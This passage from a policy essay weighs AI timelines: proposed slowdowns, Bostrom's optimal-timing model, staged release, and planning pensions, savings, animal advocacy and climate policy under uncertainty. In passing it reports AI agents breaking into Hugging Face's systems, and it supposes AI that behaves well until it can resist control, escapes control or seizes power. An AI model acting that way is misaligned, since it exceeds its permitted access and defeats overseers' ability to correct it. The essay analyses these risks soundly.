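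Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

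### Proposals to slow AI down

If society has too little time to adapt, another option is to ask AI developers to slow down. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sought "an extra year or two". Employees of AI companies had argued for pacing in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

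Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators might find reasons to slow development, but their presence alone does not delay it.

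Companies have shown that they can stop some training when they want to. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That same month, Anthropic announced that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The companies were trying to control their own systems, not to give hospitals or legislatures time to prepare.

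The US government has declined to impose a slowdown. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-weight models.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strong restrictions for a different reason. They think limits on access can gain a few months at most, and that a government seeking a longer delay would need growing powers over what people may publish and research. They prefer to invest in resilience, but concede that American governments have done little to build it. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

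### Whether rivals would continue

A pause by the leading company gains no more time than its lead. Suppose the leader would build a dangerous capability in January and its closest rival in June. If the leader pauses for a year, the capability still arrives in June, so the pause gains five months.

The pause might even leave defenders worse off. If the rival published its model openly in June, everyone would get the capability at the same time. Without the pause, the leader could have built the capability in January, kept its model closed, and given defenders five months to use it first. This assumes that the rival makes progress independently, since a rival that learns by copying the leader's models would slow down too.

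In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds a pause by the front-runner relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. He notes that the current lead is only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but if it exempted national security, it might push the work into the military. An international ban could stop development in every country, so it might become permanent, and the system for enforcing it might become oppressive.

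Gaining an extra year or two would therefore require rivals to slow down as well, including the Chinese companies that make the open-weight models AISI tested. Bostrom suggests a limited version: the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle. Such a deal would need an American president who wanted it, but it would be easier to verify than a ban on every dangerous model, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips.

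### The cost of delay

Delay could also lead to more deaths. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

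Waiting becomes worthwhile when safety research can lower the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces that chance, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives the longest expected life is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If *p* is 20% and research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4%. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is about eight months, and the model recommends launching with a 19% chance of killing everyone. People keep dying during the wait, and slow research does not reduce the danger enough to make up for it.

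In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. In these models, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This is a serious answer to anyone who thinks delay does no harm, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and Bostrom says an overall verdict would have to include other factors. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait to avoid extinction. The models also treat the quality of life after a successful launch as fixed. If a few more years of preparation would spread the benefits more widely or prevent a harmful lock-in, waiting would be more valuable than the models imply.

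Delay would also reduce income. If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, a one-year delay would leave income about 1% lower in every later year. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But workers with few savings who would lose their jobs could use the extra time to prepare, so delay could both hurt and help the poor.

### Gradual release

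Another proposal is to release AI in stages instead of stopping it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends that companies first give a new system to a limited group and widen access later. The company can then watch how people use the system, and others can prepare before everyone has it.

Gradual release also gives people experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Bostrom warns that if developers stopped building new models while chips and algorithms kept improving, progress could be explosive once they resumed. People would then face a much more capable system without having lived with the ones in between. This is an argument for smaller steps rather than a long pause in development followed by a sudden release.

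The claim that small steps let society adapt is plausible but depends on three conditions. The steps have to be far enough apart for people to learn from each one and act on it. The lessons have to apply to later systems, which is more likely for lessons about fraud than for lessons about AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. And rivals must not release an equivalent system in the meantime. The approach does not work for a model released with open weights, because its developer cannot narrow access again if something goes wrong.

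### A year or two against decades

Even if everyone agreed to delay AI by a year or two, the delay would be short compared with the decades that societies needed to adapt to electricity or cars. If every date in Scott Alexander's forecast for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs were two years later, the chance of such AI arriving by 2034 would fall from 50% to about 43%. A project due to finish in 2034 would be somewhat more likely to finish before the AI arrived, but the difference is too small to justify starting or abandoning a pension reform.

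The extra time would matter far more for defences against misuse. If rivals kept to the slowdown, it would add 12 to 24 months of warning before the next dangerous capability appeared, on top of the four to seven months before it spread. That could be enough to replace the most exposed systems in hospitals, or to draft and apply a narrow law, since some recent ones took effect within a year of signing. It would not be enough to finish replacing a country's power grid. Officials would need plans and money ready at the start, because a government that spent the first year deciding what to do could use up most of the delay.

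## How should people plan when they do not know the timeline?

A finance minister deciding whether to start a pension reform can't wait for forecasters to agree on when transformative AI will arrive. She has to consider what the reform would be worth for each possible arrival date. The timeline argument gives her a reason to drop the reform only if AI is almost certain to arrive before it brings benefits, or if the same effort would do far more good preparing for an early arrival.

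### The value of a slow reform

Slow projects usually pay out over many years, and AI may arrive partway through. Let *b* be the benefit in a year without transformative AI, *S*(*t*) the chance that no transformation has come by year *t*, and *r* the share of the benefit that survives one. The expected benefit is the sum, over all the years in which the project pays, of

*b* × [*S*(*t*) + *r*(1 − *S*(*t*))]

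The value of *r* depends on the project. It is near zero for looking for a drug that AI would soon find anyway, and could exceed one for making a rule about who receives income from AI.

Suppose a reform would produce the same benefit every year from 2037 to 2056. Scott Alexander's 2026 forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so *S*, the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, is 0.5 in 2034 and 0.25 in 2045. Assume that *S* falls linearly between those years and then stays at 0.25, which if anything overstates the reform's value. The 20 yearly values of *S* add up to 5.8. If AGI's arrival ends the benefit entirely, the reform's expected value is 5.8/20, or about 29%, of what it would be without AGI. If half the benefit survives, the figure is about 65%. If *S* instead kept falling at the same rate after 2045, it would reach zero in 2056, and the two figures would be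 22% and 61%.

Alexander's dates are for AGI, and his median estimate for the diffusion gap between AGI and a transformed society is ten years. Making all his dates ten years later raises the share that the reform keeps to 46%, even if nothing survives. His dates also assume no international pause in AI research, but Astral Codex Ten gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause while people could still stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

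Multiplying out the median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implies roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The table assumes that the chance starts at zero in 2026 and rises in a straight line between these dates.

| Dates used | Value kept if nothing survives (*r* = 0) | Value kept if half survives (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's dates for AGI | 29% | 65% |
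| Alexander's dates plus ten years | 46% | 73% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 67% | 83% |

If the reform would normally produce $4 of benefit for every dollar spent, it would still produce $1.16 in the worst of these cases, and $2.67 if the experts' dates are right and nothing survives. To reject it because of AI alone, the minister would have to believe both that nothing survives and that *S* averages less than 25% over the 20 years.

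Even a small chance of early AI makes a reform a bad investment if it would barely cover its costs in ordinary times, but such a reform was already a doubtful choice.

### Planning with a broad distribution

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody has enough evidence to be confident in either short or long timelines. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He also shows that Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known "short" forecast is broad. By his reading, it gave AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. Under that forecast, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

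Ord warns policymakers against two bad responses to this uncertainty. Some may choose whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when a hurried response is all that is possible. People who give up on slow work because AI is "probably" coming make the same mistake as the mayor, because they treat a probable outcome as certain.

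Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and begin to have influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so he estimates that a book keeps 80% of its expected value. This is too generous, because the chance that AI has arrived keeps rising after the book begins to have influence. By his dates, *S*, the chance that AI has not yet arrived, falls from about 80% in 2031 to 50% in 2038. A book whose influence was spread evenly over those years would still keep about 65% of its value.

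### Leverage

Probabilities are only half of the calculation. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and an unlikely timeline may deserve attention if the leverage there is high. Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects, one that helps only if AI arrives by 2034 and one that helps only if it arrives later. If *p* is the chance of the early date, the early project is better when its leverage is more than

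(1 − *p*)/*p*

times that of the other. On Alexander's dates *p* is 50%, so the early project has only to do more good in its own scenario than the late one does in the other. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures *p* is about 12%, and the early project would have to do about seven times as much good.

People who want to make the arrival of AI go well sometimes say that their efforts would do more good if it comes early, because fewer people are preparing for that case and the danger that AI will seize control is greater, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but gives reasons why later arrival could offer more leverage. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more years to raise money and train researchers. The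 effective altruism community, which does much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would become two to six times as large in the eight years from 2027 to 2035. People would also understand the problem better by then, and AI would probably improve more gradually once it took over its own research.

Preventing an AI takeover also does more good if the future that follows is good. Two Forethought researchers estimated how good it would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement and cooperation. They rated a future with automation in 2035 about 30–50% more valuable than one with automation in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to take control. They also rated 2045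 lower than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, particularly China's, to have more influence by then.

By these estimates, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Overall, Forethought thinks efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years.

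The estimates are weak evidence. The researchers who made them call several inputs guesses they cannot explain, and say the ranking could have reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day or used a slightly different model. One researcher's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the stated total is 0.14. A more reliable point is that a person's leverage depends on what she can do and how soon.

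Forethought's other conclusion matters more for slow social adaptation. The note separates work to prevent a takeover from work to improve the future if no takeover happens, such as making coups harder or helping societies reason better. Forethought thinks the second kind probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, because civilisation is then more likely to survive and benefit from it. Much institutional reform is work of this kind. Leverage can justify moving a security researcher to urgent work, but it may also be a reason for someone skilled at building courts or electoral commissions to keep doing that.

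### When faster projects should win

A discount for AI should still change some decisions. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) suggests reducing a project's expected impact by something like 10% for each year until it takes effect. At that rate, a benefit three years away keeps 73% of its value and one ten years away keeps 35%, so the slower project must do 2.1 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. If it would do only one and a half times as much, the money should go to the faster project, even though the slower one would have been better without AI.

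The rate matters a lot. Alexander's dates imply that the chance of no AGI falls by about 6% a year after 2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute's imply about 2–3% a year over the next few decades. At 6% a year, the slow project needs only about one and a half times the benefit, so the choice would be nearly even. A planner who treats 10% as a neutral default is taking a fairly strong position on timelines.

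Toby Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. Few projects have such an advantage, but new research fields and international treaties sometimes do. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and he says it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone.

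He also thinks people confuse regret with error. A civil servant who spends six years on a reform that AI makes pointless will feel foolish, but if the chance of that was one in four and the reform was valuable enough, she chose well. The same reasoning applies to someone who prepared for an early arrival that never came.

People can divide the work of preparing for different timelines. Ord recommends that governments and the AI safety community make sure someone is working on each plausible timeline, while individuals specialise in what they can do best. He thinks governments still do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for a late one. This division of labour fails if everyone reads the same forecast and shifts to preparing for the same timeline.

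### Plans that work at several dates

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most of the necessary actions hardly depend on when AGI arrives. He wrote that whether it is eight years away or twenty-five, governments need competent staff and serious AI regulation, and companies need better ways to assess the risks of their systems. He granted that timelines of one year and a hundred years would call for different plans.

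Readers raised good counterexamples to Brundage's claim. One pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half of its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. An AI safety researcher wrote that with five years left he would scale up the best existing methods, with ten he would look for new ideas, and with twenty he would train other people. The claim therefore holds better for building general competence than for expensive projects whose only benefit is far in the future.

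Dividing a slow project into stages can make it less dependent on the date of transformation. The values below are invented to illustrate this for a pension ministry, except the probabilities, which are Alexander's and are treated here as applying to that date.

| Plan | Value if AI arrives by 2034 (50%) | Value if 2035–2045 (25%) | Value if later (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments to the poorest pensioners | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 |
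| Full reform that pays only when complete | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Reform in stages, each useful alone | 3 | 5 | 11 | 5.5 |

The staged reform has the highest expected value, although it is not the best plan for any of the three periods. A ministry might correct its records first, then protect the poorest, then change the pension formula. Each stage needs political approval, and a later government might stop halfway, so the table shows a lower payoff for staging in the late case.

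### The animal-advocacy debate

Animal advocates have had to apply this reasoning to their budgets. Many of their campaigns, such as those that persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, take years to have an effect, and advocates expected the larger struggle against factory farming to last decades.

In *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, Taylor (2025) described his implicit goal as helping to end factory farming by 2100 and building a strong community of advocates for wild animals. Assuming a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, he proposed a new goal of aligning advanced AI and the people who control it with animals' interests by 2030. Advocates might approach decision-makers at AI companies in California or Beijing instead of educating the general public.

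Taylor's 2030 deadline is at the early end of his range, so by his figures AGI would probably arrive later. One reader also objected to the range, calculating from a survey of AI researchers that the median date for full automation was 2073. Taylor still wanted to keep some work aimed at later dates, and thought most of his suggested projects would be useful whenever AGI came. Meat-substitute factories and contacts at AI companies, for example, would keep their value.

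A post from the same year, *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, sets out several alternatives. Advocates who doubt that they can predict or influence a world with transformative AI could seek immediate results, such as by helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter. The post warns that this differs from carrying on as usual, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. With a 10% yearly discount, such a campaign loses 27–41% of its value before the first animal benefits. The post nevertheless expresses the least optimism about the shift to quick results. The shift would make factory farming less likely to end before AI arrives, and the post predicts that the effects of ending it will matter far more in the long run, which depends on a high *r*.

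Some advocates think there is no future in which AI transforms society and factory farming continues. They expect either that AI progress will slow down or that superintelligence will make the world so strange that today's farms, companies and laws no longer matter. They criticise colleagues who expect AI to perfect cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, but also expect the farm lobby to block it just as it does today. They have found a real inconsistency, because anyone who predicts that AI will revolutionise the laboratory but leave everything else alone should explain why.

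However, the claim is incomplete as an argument against ordinary campaigns. If it is right, *r* is zero for a pledge about cages, but *S* does not change. If AI slows down, the pledge has its full effect, and it also does good in the years before superintelligence arrives. There may be many such years, since even *AI 2027* predicts that AI will spread gradually until close to strong AGI.

Other advocates reply that AI does not excuse people from helping animals. One of them argues that his work makes sense whether AI changes little, kills everyone or brings utopia, and that persuading people that animals matter will be useful in nearly any future he can imagine. His argument is strong for animals helped before AI arrives, but harder to defend for what happens afterwards. Critics note that companies have felt justified in dropping cage-free pledges when egg prices rose by about 40%, so a company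 with no human workers in an unrecognisable economy might drop them more easily.

Lizka and West offer the most useful approach to this disagreement, which is to sort projects by the kind of world they are meant to affect. For work aimed at a roughly normal world, they count only the benefits that come before the transformation, and discount them for the chance that it comes early. For work aimed at a transformed world, they require a specific reason to think the effect will last and be good. High stakes alone don't justify such work, because an action with unpredictable effects may be as likely to do harm as good.

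This makes a large difference for corporate pledges. An estimate for Anima International's work in Poland assumed that pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West got 9 years using an alternative curve that allows for AI, although they call the curve oversimplified. Nine years of better conditions may still be worth the cost of a campaign, but campaigns that looked only slightly worthwhile at 37 years would no longer be worth it.

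Few projects pass Lizka and West's stricter test for the transformed world. They suggest watching for laws that could preserve factory farming after it no longer serves an economic purpose, such as the requirement that the US government buy surplus farm products. They doubt that training today's AI models to care about animals will do much, since companies may train future systems differently. They find no strong project whose effects would clearly last through the transformation, and conclude that the field does not yet need radical change. The review took about two days, so its recommendations deserve less weight than its method, which would work equally well for pensions or schools.

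### Saving for retirement

In January 2026 Elon Musk said on the podcast *Moonshots* that people should not worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "It won't matter." He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will have an income large enough to buy whatever they want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, Fortune). He admitted to being more optimistic than most people. The columnist Allison Schrager, who also calls herself an optimist about AI, replied that even AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics (Schrager, 2026, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*).

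Take a 45-year-old who earns $50,000 a year after tax and will retire in 2046. If she saves nothing, she will have a state pension of $15,000. If she saves a tenth of her income and earns 4% a year after inflation, she will have about $11,000 a year more for 20 years. Suppose that she values equal percentage changes in spending equally, which economists represent with a logarithm, and counts all years alike. Saving costs her ln(50/45) = 0.105 in each working year. If she needs the money, it gains her ln(26/15) = 0.550 in each year of retirement. Saving is therefore better than not saving as long as the chance that she will need it is above

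0.105/0.550 = 19%

She should save even on Alexander's dates, with *S* held at 25% after 2045. The case for saving is much stronger on the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, because the chance that AGI has not arrived is then about 67% when she retires and 40% near the end of her retirement. She might reasonably save less than she would without AI, especially if she has pressing needs now.

Both calculations assume that her savings become worthless as soon as AI arrives, the assumption most favorable to Musk's advice. Abundance would make her savings unnecessary only if she received a share of it. If AI took her job before that happened, she would need her savings sooner than she had planned. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI will create an underclass lasting more than a generation, but he adds that such a class could last longer than a person's money, "so you still might want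 to prepare."

Many Americans have little protection against even a short loss of income. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses. Cash savings would help people through a job loss at any date, with or without AI, while money locked in a pension until 2046 would not. Someone who takes short timelines seriously therefore has more reason to move her savings somewhere accessible than to stop saving.

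## Who is responsible for what happens in the meantime?

When people expect transformative AI to arrive affects whom they see as responsible for preparing for it. If it arrives in three years, the leaders of a few AI laboratories and of the governments able to supervise them have the most influence over the outcome, and they have to act now. If it takes forty years, legislatures will write most of the rules, courts will decide who pays for harm, and schools and employers will train two generations of workers. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in about 2039. Her teachers can do little to prepare her if AI transforms society in 2029, but a great deal if it does so in the 2060s.

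The expected arrival date of advanced AI doesn't cancel the duties people already have. A pensions minister who thinks AI laboratories matter more than she does still has to pay pensioners. Problems arise when someone drops a duty because of a forecast and nobody else takes it up.

### Eric Schmidt's bet on climate change

On 1 October 2024 Schmidt spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. The interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that Schmidt said he thought the world would miss the goals regardless, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI.

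Schmidt mentioned better batteries and power lines that lose less electricity, but said AI's needs would swamp such improvements. He was sure conservation would not be enough, and expected companies to become more efficient to avoid large power bills. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports that he also called AI a "universal technology" and the arrival of an "alien intelligence". Presumably he meant that it could help with almost any problem, including this one.

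The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and that people should take the possible conflict of interest seriously. He also argued in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that nearly all of AI's benefits were still promises, while there was a stronger case that it would harm the environment. He accused Schmidt of conflating different kinds of AI. Generative models use most of the power, but smaller, specialised systems seemed more likely to help with the climate. Marcus said "Society has to have a vote here" and wanted independent scientists to estimate the odds and costs of Schmidt's bet.

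Marcus doubted that generative AI could help because it failed at river-crossing puzzles, but such models now reason far better than they did in 2024. That makes his distinction between useful and wasteful kinds of AI less clear, though better reasoning does not by itself show that the models will reduce emissions.

His point about money is less dated. Schmidt's financial interest does not make his claim false, but it means he may not lose if he is wrong, as someone making a bet normally would. His investments could do well even if AI never reduces emissions, and the people harmed by climate change would bear the loss.

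Schmidt still has such an interest. He signed *Big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026) as co-founder and chairman of Bolt, a data-centre and energy company. In it he urged technology companies to build data centres next to their own power sources, and argued that this would protect households from higher electricity bills. He did not discuss emissions, which would depend on whether those sources were solar panels or gas turbines.

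### Why waiting is costly when emissions accumulate

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so warming depends roughly on how much people have emitted in total. Climate scientists therefore speak of a *carbon budget*, the total that people can emit while keeping warming below a given limit (McLaren 2020, *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*). Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes, which would last about three and a half years at that rate.

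Schmidt was right that the world would miss this goal. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the carbon budget study, said in November 2025 that staying below 1.5°C was "no longer plausible" (Technology Networks, *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025*, 2025). Governments are also as badly organised as Schmidt thought. According to the United Nations, greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, but countries' planned measures would cut them by at most 15% (German news agency report, *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, 2026).

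There is still reason to cut emissions after a warming target has been missed, because each further tonne emitted does harm. Warming of 1.7°C, for example, does less damage than warming of 2°C.

An example shows how waiting for AI can increase total emissions. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and could cut this to zero in equal steps over 20 years. Suppose also that very capable AI will arrive in ten years and make the cuts four times as fast.

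| Plan | Total emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Start now, with no help from AI | 400 |
| Start now, and go four times as fast once AI arrives | 325 |
| Wait ten years for AI, then finish in five | 500 |
| Wait ten years, find that AI doesn't help, then take 20 years | 800 |

Waiting for AI can be worse than starting now, even if AI does everything people hope. If the reduction takes *D* years without AI and *d* years with it, waiting emits less only if AI arrives in under (*D* − *d*)/2 years, which here is seven and a half. Even if AI could end all emissions overnight, it would have to arrive within ten years for waiting to emit less. The best plan in the table combines early cuts with AI, and presenting the two as alternatives leaves that plan out.

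AI might also help people remove carbon dioxide from the air later. That would weaken the argument, because emissions would be partly reversible. But new removal methods now offset only about 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions each year, according to the geographer Julia Pongratz in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*. That is about two million tonnes. Later removal would also not help people already harmed by heat or floods.

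### Promised technologies and delay

People have often expected a future technology to make climate policy easier. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), McLaren and Markusson traced such promises through three decades of negotiations. Each time governments changed how they expressed the goal, new technologies became prominent.

| Main negotiations | Form of the goal | Promised technologies |
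|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Cleaner fuels; capturing carbon at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration in the air | Burning plants for energy and burying the carbon |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A carbon budget | Removing carbon to balance remaining emissions |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature limit | Removing carbon after an overshoot; reflecting sunlight |

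McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication" because they raised hopes of better options later, which made costly and unpopular measures seem less urgent at the time. They do not accuse anyone of planning this, since scientists and modellers may have made the promises in good faith.

The promise of carbon capture delayed emissions cuts partly through the economic models that governments use. These models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target, and they discount future costs. At 5% a year, $100 spent thirty years from now counts as $23 today, so capturing carbon later can look cheaper than closing a coal plant now, even at three times the price. When modellers added carbon capture, the results shifted towards slower cuts in the near term. The idea of "capture-ready" plants also helped companies keep building fossil-fuel power stations.

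Emissions kept rising, and carbon capture got little further than research facilities, even though most of the modelled paths to the target relied on it by then. McLaren says carbon capture had changed from an economic preference into a central part of the plan.

The study can't show how much of the delay these promises caused, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Politicians who disliked costly measures might have postponed them anyway. McLaren and Markusson take their national examples mainly from Britain and say that the patterns are not tightly correlated. They also concentrate on technologies that disappointed, whereas solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Budget.

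The study suggests that the old pattern is repeating with AI if governments weaken their climate plans and cite future AI as the reason, or if modellers assume savings that nobody has yet achieved. Schmidt's remark shows only one influential person's attitude. The history also can't show whether AI will deliver. Companies are already building AI on a huge scale, which they never did with carbon capture, so the promise is more credible. That strengthens the case for waiting, but it also makes the promise more tempting to use as an excuse.

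### The best defence of the bet

Schmidt may have meant only that governments should not restrict AI to save energy, which is compatible with cutting emissions everywhere else. That narrower claim can be defended if AI saves more carbon than it adds.

AI might pass that test fairly easily. ITPro cites a 2024 Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would emit 2.5 billion tons through 2030, three times as much as they would without generative AI. Generative AI would then account for about 1.7 billion tons, or two weeks of the world's current emissions. To offset this from 2025 through 2030, AI would have to lower global emissions by an average of about 0.7%. Hassabis made a similar argument in a 2025 interview quoted in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). He granted that AI would need a lot of energy but expected the gains for the climate alone to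 "far outweigh" that.

The forecast may now be too low. In his 2026 article, Schmidt cites a projection that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, more than triple their share in 2024. A major advance in batteries or nuclear fusion could still save far more than the target.

One answer to the objection that AI can't fix bad organisation is that cheap technology reduces the need for organisation, because people buy it without waiting for a treaty. If AI made clean power much cheaper, it could get around some of the political failure that Schmidt described. Solar power already shows how this can work, but its price fell over decades of government subsidies and manufacturing experience, so its success also depended on slow early work.

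This argument supports building AI while cutting emissions, but not giving up on the cuts because AI will take care of them. Schmidt's words could mean either. Disconnect complains that he offered only two futures, missing the climate goals without AI or missing them with it, and that he never considered taking the climate seriously in either.

### Whether short timelines narrow attention

Wang heard people at San Francisco parties say that AI would solve manufacturing and climate change. He thinks such remarks reflect a wider habit among people who expect superintelligence soon, who come to care only about questions that affect how fast AI develops. In his 2025 letter, he calls this way of thinking "obsessively short term".

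Wang's best evidence is that AI depends on slow work. China's capacity to generate electricity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times as large in 2024, while American capacity barely grew. A country that neglected its power stations because it expected AI to fix everything soon could lack the electricity to run the AI. He adds that the AI laboratories show few signs of planning for the legal reforms that would let AI do the work of doctors and lawyers.

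His letter is a personal essay, and remarks at parties show that some people think this way, but not how many. His belief in a long future after 2027 doesn't refute short timelines either. He says he is not a sceptic about AI, and he disagrees with people who treat the arrival of superintelligence as the finish line.

Loi and colleagues make the charge more systematically in a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They argue that many people begin by assuming that AGI might come and end up taking it for granted. AGI then becomes a constraint on every other policy, when it should be one outcome that societies can promote or avoid. People ask how to align a superintelligence that is coming anyway, instead of what kinds of AI they want and who should build it. Loi and colleagues give the example of relying on AI to develop fusion power,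 and ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or solves the energy problem but not the shortage of water near data centres.

Loi and colleagues also object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present injustice. They note that this reasoning suits AI companies, because worrying about extinction does not threaten this year's profits.

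The paper is right about anyone who plans as though the date were fixed. It is less fair to people who give a range of dates and try to change them, such as those who propose slowing AI down. It also says that present harms can't get proper attention while calculations of this kind dominate, but counts of papers and researchers are evidence against this. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also counts over 400 people working on such concerns at Microsoft, compared with roughly 125 working on alignment or extinction risk at all companies combined. These are rough figures from a group with a side in the dispute, and they measure research, not ministers' attention. Still, they make it hard to believe that long-term fears have crowded out everything else.

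Ignoring a likely upheaval can be just as irresponsible as ignoring the present. The AI Futures Project recalls how the economist Tyler Cowen described opinion about COVID-19 on 3 March 2020. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster, while others thought one unlikely because the world seldom changes so quickly, even if they could not say what would prevent it. The group thinks that governments should have acted on their best guess and that many people instead treated uncertainty as proof of safety.

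One example chosen in hindsight shows little about how often alarms are justified, and the group itself mentions a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But the argument doesn't depend on most alarms being right. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expect AGI relatively late, imply roughly a 20% chance of it by 2039. An official shouldn't ignore that chance, but it is far too small to excuse neglecting everything else in the meantime.

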